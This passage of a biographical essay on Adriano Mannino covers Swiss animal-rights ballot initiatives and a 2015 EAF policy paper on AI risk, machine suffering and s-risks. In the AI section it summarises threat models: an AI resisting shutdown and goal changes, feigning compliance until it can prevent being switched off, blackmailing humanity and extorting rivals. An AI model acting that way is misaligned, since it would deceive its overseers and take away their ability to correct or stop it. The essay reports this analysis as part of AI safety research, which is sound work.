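Sentience Politics worked on animals already familiar to voters. According to its *Transparency*, it began in 2014 as an EAF project, while the EA Forum attributes it to the Giordano Bruno Foundation. Both accounts could be right, because EAF did not replace GBS Schweiz until 2015. Neither names individual founders. Mannino was president of Sentience Politics in 2016, and the Parmenides Foundation credits him with co-founding and leading an unnamed animal rights organisation, presumably the same one.

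Sentience Politics became an independent association in 2017. *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*, published by the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), names Meret Schneider and Sophie Kwass as the association's new directors and gives Mannino no role. Research on animal advocacy moved to the new Sentience Institute, which EAF supported with $60,000. EAF kept the project on wild animal suffering, where Ozy Brennan and Persis Eskander continued the kind of research Mannino had called for in 2015.

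### Rights for primates

Mannino was the third of four authors on the paper on primates, after the lawyers Raffael Fasel and Charlotte Blattner. The German original, *Grundrechte für Primaten* (2016), proposed amending the constitution of the canton of Basel-Stadt to give non-human primates a right to life and a right to bodily and mental integrity.

The authors argued that Swiss animal welfare law protects primates too weakly because it always lets officials weigh an animal's interests against human ones, whereas a fundamental right has a core that no benefit to others can override. They cited an experiment in Fribourg, approved by the cantonal commission, in which researchers implanted probes in the brains of two macaques, cut their spinal cords to paralyse one hand, and had them pick food out of small hollows for months before killing them.

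The proposal was limited in scope. Zoos could still keep primates if they didn't harm them or kill them arbitrarily, and scientists could still do research that placed no burden on the animals. A person could kill a primate if there were no other way to save a child. The proposal also covered few animals. Laboratories in Basel-Stadt used nearly 180 primates in 2014, 71 per cent of the Swiss total, and Basel Zoo had about 130 more. Its authors saw wider value in the precedent, and said they had begun with primates for practical reasons.

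Sentience Politics launched the initiative in June 2016. Fasel, Blattner and colleagues write in a blog post for the Nonhuman Rights Project that they drafted it with Schneider and Kwass. The campaign collected 3,080 valid signatures, but the cantonal parliament declared the initiative invalid. Blattner and Fasel's *The Swiss primate case* describes the three-year legal dispute that followed, which ended in September 2020 when the Federal Supreme Court ordered a vote.

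The victory in court had a severe limitation. According to the official voter booklet, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Darüber stimmen wir am 13. Februar 2022 ab* (2022), the new rights would have bound mainly the canton and its municipalities, which kept no primates. They would have had little or no effect on the zoo or private laboratories, and local industry had stopped keeping primates years before. The government also argued that the change would dilute human rights. The initiative's supporters replied that existing law regulates how people may use, injure and kill animals, and so can't protect the animals' basic interests.

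On 13 February 2022, voters rejected the initiative by 38,150 votes to 12,895, according to Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022). The vote was 74.74 per cent against, on a turnout of 50.97 per cent.

### Cultured meat and factory farming

Rorheim, Mannino and colleagues dealt with far more animals in the other 2016 paper, *Cultured Meat*. They wrote that farmers rear more than 60 billion a year for meat in industrial conditions. They doubted that most people would become vegetarian in their lifetimes, and recommended growing meat from animal cells instead. They called for funding for academic research, efforts to inform the public, and government support through subsidies and suitable regulation.

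Cost was a major obstacle. One producer reported spending about €36,200 per kilogram in 2016, down from €650,000 for a burger unveiled in 2013. By one expert's estimate, only about five researchers worldwide worked on the technology full time. Laboratories also usually fed the cells serum from the blood of unborn calves. The paper accepted the ethical objection to this practice and maintained that only meat grown without animal ingredients would be acceptable.

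Some critics feared that a technical fix would leave attitudes to animals unchanged. The paper argues in reply that people who eat meat have a motive to defend the habit, and that caring about animals becomes easier once they no longer need to defend it. This is a plausible guess, but the paper gives no direct evidence for it.

Sentience Politics later tried to change farming through a national ballot initiative. EAF wrote that such an initiative had been a goal from the start, so the ambition dates from Mannino's time, but his successors ran the campaign. Stahl (2023), in *Massentierhaltungsinitiative scheitert*, dates its launch to 2018, and Philipp Ryf, then co-president of Sentience Politics, was one of its leaders.

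According to the Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative* (2022), the initiative would have banned factory farming and made protecting farm animals' dignity a constitutional requirement. The 2018 standards of the organic farming association Bio Suisse would have become the legal minimum, with a transition of up to 25 years and matching rules for imports. The government replied that Swiss law already protects each animal's welfare, regardless of how many animals a farmer keeps. It offered a milder amendment without the organic standards or import rules, but parliament rejected both the initiative and the amendment.

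On 25 September 2022, 37.1 per cent of voters supported the initiative, on a turnout of 52.3 per cent (Federal Statistical Office, 2022). Basel-Stadt was the only canton in favour, with 55 per cent. Its voters had rejected rights for primates by almost three to one seven months earlier, so they were evidently more willing to improve farm animals' conditions than to give animals constitutional rights.

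Stahl reports that in a survey after the vote, most people agreed that factory-like fattening farms were unworthy of Switzerland, but most also expected a yes vote to raise food prices. In a post-mortem that Naoki Peter, another co-president, published on the EA Forum, Ryf concluded that Sentience Politics, which had launched the initiative alone, should have looked for allies sooner. He thought the initiative might have won more support with fewer demands, and that it had lacked credible farmers to speak for it until late in the campaign.

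## Artificial intelligence as a source of risk and of suffering

Years before the Swiss animal initiatives, on which only humans could vote, Mannino objected to a proposal to let human wishes alone guide an extremely powerful AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this proposal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). As he explains in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, such an AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves perfectly. It would follow these wishes only as far as most people's agreed.

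In *CEV*, Tomasik called the restriction to humans arbitrary, since one could just as well include animals, the dead or people who might have been born. Mannino wrote in the LessWrong comments on that essay that "the only non-arbitrary 'we' is the community of all minds/consciousnesses". He also thought that most people's moral motivation was weak. Even altruists might want, deep down, to feel important or to have company, and an AI that extrapolated their wishes might give them that. He suggested building utilitarianism into the AI instead, which he considered by definition the safest option for everyone to whom things can matter.

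Ben Pace, another commenter, replied that CEV would draw on people's deepest values, including those that made Mannino fear a selfish result. Pace thought that the wish to include every being was itself part of the human sense of fairness, and that if the AI extrapolated chickens' values too, the result would contain "a lot of chicken feed".

When someone asked how a chicken was supposed to follow ethical rules, Mannino answered that it didn't have to, since many humans can't either and still matter because they can fare well or badly. A commenter called "see" objected that an ethics for humans has to start from what humans are, and that they will never value chickens as much as their own children. "Too bad for them!" Mannino replied. He argued that if ethics depended on the inclinations of each kind of agent, sadistic racists ought to practise sadistic racism. The commenter fubarobfusco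 disagreed that this was a problem, because we can condemn the racists by our own standards without calling those standards objective.

Mannino was right that a being can matter without being able to follow rules. That determines whose interests count, but CEV is a method for deciding what to do. An AI that followed only human wishes would still protect chickens if well-informed humans wanted it to. Mannino doubted that they would want this, and nobody has a way to check.

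His alternative, a utilitarian AI, has its own risks. It counts everyone but may sacrifice some of them for a larger total. A classical utilitarian AI would also have reason to fill the universe with happy beings, which Mannino himself did not think urgent. Another participant in the thread warned that if the builders of an AI are allowed to exclude values they dislike, everyone has a reason to build one first, and they race instead of deliberating carefully. Tomasik later added a note to his essay that he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems.

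### The 2015 policy paper

Mannino returned to the subject for a wider public as first author of *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), an EAF discussion paper dated 12 November 2015. *Künstliche Intelligenz* called for politicians and the public to treat the opportunities and risks of AI as a global priority, like climate change or the prevention of war. His co-authors were David Althaus, Jonathan Erhardt and Lukas Gloor, who worked for EAF, Adrian Hutter, a physicist in Basel, and Thomas Metzinger, a professor of philosophy in Mainz. Eight other professors, several of them AI researchers, endorsed the main points. An English summary, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed in December.

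The paper begins with technology already in use. In the American stock market crash of 2010, trading algorithms interacted in ways nobody foresaw, and some major shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value within minutes before recovering. According to the paper, a similar failure of military systems would be less likely to end with a return to normal. The paper adopts four requirements from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People should be able to understand how an AI works and predict what it will do, early enough to step in. It should also be hard to manipulate, and it should be clear who is responsible if something goes wrong.

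The argument about superintelligence, meaning intelligence that surpasses that of humans in every respect, starts from the claim that people can probably build it. Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, while engineers can work deliberately and borrow from biology. Microprocessors also switch millions of times faster than neurons, and software is easy to copy. The paper cited a survey of the hundred most-cited AI experts, a majority of whom thought a machine would probably reach the human level before 2050.

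A superintelligent machine could have any goal. The paper argues that it is a mistake to expect every superintelligence to take an interest in ethics, as typical humans do. Some critics object that giving an AI human values would enslave it. The paper replies that an AI has no "true" goal before somebody builds it, so its makers are not overriding one, and that parents likewise shape their children's values without enslaving them.

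Some intermediate goals are useful whatever the final goal is. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems, for example, will prove more of them if it keeps running, acquires more computers, becomes more intelligent and prevents anyone from changing its goal. If it can improve itself, each improvement may make the next one easier, and its intelligence could grow very quickly. An AI whose goals gave no weight to sentient beings would cause death and suffering wherever doing so served those goals.

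The authors argued that humans could not rely on switching off a superintelligence, because it would foresee this and behave as its makers wished until it had found a way to prevent it. It might also exploit unknown security flaws in banks or nuclear arsenals to blackmail humanity. If the first attempt to give it ethical goals failed, humanity might therefore not get another.

The final step concerns small probabilities. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause and q the share of the risk that a precaution removes. Valued in the same units as the loss, the precaution is worth its cost C if

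p × q × L > C

As an invented example, if the probability is one in a thousand and eight billion lives are at stake, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation. That would justify a very large budget.

The formula works only if someone can estimate q, and in 2015 hardly anyone knew which precautions would help. A precaution that made matters worse would have a negative q, so the larger the possible loss, the stronger the case against taking it. The authors also set the bar too low when they wrote that AI should be a global priority if the probability of their scenarios is more than infinitesimal, because many imaginable disasters meet that test. Their case doesn't depend on so low a bar, though, since they thought superintelligence was likely within the century.

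The step about intermediate goals is more open to doubt because it assumes an AI that pursues its goal as rationally and thoroughly as possible. A system with modest or conflicting goals might have much less reason to seize resources or resist being switched off. But people would need to know how to build such a system reliably, which is a reason for the safety research the authors wanted.

### When could a machine suffer?

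The last chapter asks whether people might harm machines. It uses four conditions for suffering proposed by Metzinger, all of which a machine would have to meet:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a phenomenal self-model, meaning that it experiences itself as a self.
3. It can represent negative states, such as frustrated preferences, as part of that self-model.
4. Its self-model is "transparent", meaning that it can't recognise the model as a model, so what it experiences feels irrevocably real.

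A thermostat that registers a cold room fails the first condition. A person with a toothache meets all four, and can't distance themselves from the pain even if they know that the brain constructs it. The conditions make the idea of suffering more precise but don't provide a test for it, so programmers might find something in an AI that works like a self-model and still not know whether the AI feels anything.

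Mannino and colleagues reported a fairly solid consensus among experts that machines can in principle be conscious, at least if their hardware has the same functional organisation as a brain ("neuromorphic" computers). Experts disagreed about other machines, including ordinary computers that merely simulate a brain. Mannino and colleagues concluded that many sufficiently complex computers might conceivably be able to suffer, and that people should be cautious.

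Their example was the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was working towards a simulated brain. If that brain were conscious, putting it and many copies of it into a depressed state to study depression would be highly problematic. Since people might create artificial minds in enormous numbers, even a "small" mistake, such as wrongly classifying one type of computer as unconscious, could produce an astronomical number of victims. At first, these victims would probably have no rights and nobody to represent them.

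As with newly hatched fish, the possibility of so many victims is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how much people should give up to protect them. Wrongly treating machines as conscious can also do harm, as the paper's example of mine clearance suggests. If machines can't be conscious, people can send them to defuse mines without wronging them, and refusing to do so would lead to human deaths.

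### What the authors recommended

The authors wanted safety research to be funded and applicants for AI grants to identify their projects' risks and take precautions. They considered a dangerous race almost certain, because economic and military competition rewards speed over safety. To counter this, they recommended international research collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They opposed a ban on all risky AI research, arguing that it would be impractical and would quickly drive the work to countries with lower safety standards.

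For machines that might suffer, they recommended research into consciousness and supervision by ethics commissions like those that review animal experiments. In the full German text, they also say that people should avoid or delay creating artificial beings capable of suffering. Neither summary includes this demand, the most far-reaching in the paper. It is hard to reconcile with the argument against a ban, because a country that delayed such research could also lose it to a less scrupulous one.

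The German and English summaries differ in several places:

| Subject | German, November 2015 | English, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms optimising themselves to a superhuman level | to be expected | "may one day" happen |
| By 2100, AI as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees | likely | plausible |
| Experts who see greater risks in AI than in nuclear technology | quite a few | many |
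| Research that needs an ethics commission | brain-like AI that is highly likely to be able to suffer | AI that is likely to be able to suffer, particularly brain-like AI |

The English summary is thus more cautious about how quickly AI will advance, but it proposes protecting a wider range of machines. The wider range fits the chapter on consciousness better, since that chapter argued that computers unlike brains might also suffer.

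### Suffering on an astronomical scale

The policy paper discusses possible suffering on an astronomical scale last, after driverless cars and unemployment. This became the main subject at FRI. Two of Mannino's co-authors, Althaus and Gloor, argued for this focus in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, now a Center on Long-Term Risk paper, which they wrote in September 2016 and last edited in 2019. They objected that debates about the long-term future treated extinction and utopia as the only two outcomes. In the current text, whether an event counts as a risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, depends on how much suffering it would cause relative to the suffering expected in the future. An event that created 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones would count as an s-risk but hardly as an existential risk, even though happy beings would outnumber unhappy ones ten billion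 to one.

An AI indifferent to suffering might create it as a by-product. It could build armies of sentient worker robots, or simulate the Earth's past for scientific purposes, including everyone who suffered in it. Almost any such AI would have reason to expand into space for its resources, and using even a small share of them in this way could cause enormous suffering. An AI might also threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from a more compassionate rival. Anthony DiGiovanni later called the by-products "incidental" and the deliberate harms "agential" in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. A third, "natural" kind arises without anyone's intervention, like the suffering of wild animals.

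Althaus and Gloor argued that people neglect these risks partly because vast suffering is depressing to think about and because preventing extinction appeals to their wish to save themselves and their families. FRI was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks, so they expected it to find good opportunities that nobody had yet taken. That is plausible, but people can also neglect a problem because nobody knows what to do about it.

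They thought something could be done about the worst outcomes, since preventing them might require only avoiding certain kinds of failure, whereas creating a utopia requires getting nearly everything right. They called this approach to AI "worst-case AI safety".

Althaus and Gloor replied to the objection that all this is too speculative by arguing that many unlikely scenarios can together be fairly likely. With twenty independent scenarios, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. But the scenarios are not independent, because many of them require digital minds that can suffer and would all be impossible if such minds were impossible. Althaus and Gloor acknowledged that the same sources might also produce unintended happiness, though this reassures people less the more weight they give to suffering.

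It is also hard to influence events so far away. DiGiovanni answers that people need not predict the distant future in detail if they can influence which lasting state the world soon enters. An AI that defeated its rivals and then protected its goals from any change would create such a state. DiGiovanni concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which lasting states are most dangerous. Getting AI to do what people intend would not be enough to prevent suffering, because people might intend something that causes it.

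The conflict with other values is the hardest to resolve. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, so someone who expects the future to be very good has reason to work on preventing extinction first. Some add that humanity should survive so that it can work out its values later. DiGiovanni replies that in futures with s-risks, typical human values usually no longer determine what happens, so survival alone does not keep that option open. Althaus and Gloor recommended that people concerned about suffering cooperate with efforts to ensure humanity's survival, rather than fight them, and complement them by attending to what could go wrong.

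It is hard to establish how much of this comes from Mannino, since only the LessWrong comments are certainly his own words. Those comments, from 2013, already contain the central worry about tortured lives in space, and he was still one of EAF's leaders in 2016, when its board favoured FRI over its other projects. But only Althaus and Gloor signed the essay, and they credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risks". The policy paper attributes the four conditions for suffering to Metzinger but doesn't otherwise indicate which of its six authors wrote what.

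### The paper a decade later

The Effective Altruism Foundation has since marked the policy paper as out of date and no longer necessarily representative of its views, without specifying what had changed. The paper has aged well on capabilities. It described programs that taught themselves computer games as a step towards general intelligence, and general-purpose language models now write complex software and prove new theorems. It was less accurate about hardware. It predicted that the question of machine suffering would arise first with brain-like computers, but today's leading models run on conventional chips, and the paper reported much less agreement about whether computers of that kind could be conscious. The forecast of mass unemployment, which the paper attributed to many economists, covered the next ten to twenty years and so can't be judged before 2035.

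Safety research has grown a great deal since 2015, when the authors could name only one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, that gave top priority to the theoretical and technical problems of AI safety. AI companies and government institutes now employ researchers to work on these problems. Coordination has made less progress. Companies and countries are now in the race that the authors predicted, and AI has no joint international research centre like CERN.

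In 2021, Metzinger went beyond the paper's call for delay and argued in *Artificial Suffering* for a global moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of artificial conscious experience. AI companies have begun to take up the question too, and Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson 2025) considers astronomical suffering together with extinction and the failure to create anything good, partly because measures against one of these dangers may make another worse. DiGiovanni's recommendations include designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict and improving coordination and security at AI laboratories.

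Mannino now works mainly on AI's effects on human institutions. The Harvard Kennedy School lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public at the University of California, Berkeley, and as a visiting fellow at the universities of Erlangen-Nuremberg and Munich. I2SC lists his talk "Democracy in the Age of AI" and states that he was also due to start a fellowship in technology and human rights at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center in September 2025. That fellowship may have ended, because the center selects new fellows every academic year.

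In his Harvard project, Mannino examines which AI-related threats to liberal democracy are most serious, and which strategies against them are most effective for activists, policy-makers and philanthropists. The project is meant to help these groups decide how to use limited resources, much as EAF once advised donors. Power for Democracies, which evaluates civil society organisations that support democracy, funds the project and has Mannino as a senior adviser. I2SC still lists animal welfare among his interests, but the project's description mentions neither animals nor the possible suffering of machines.
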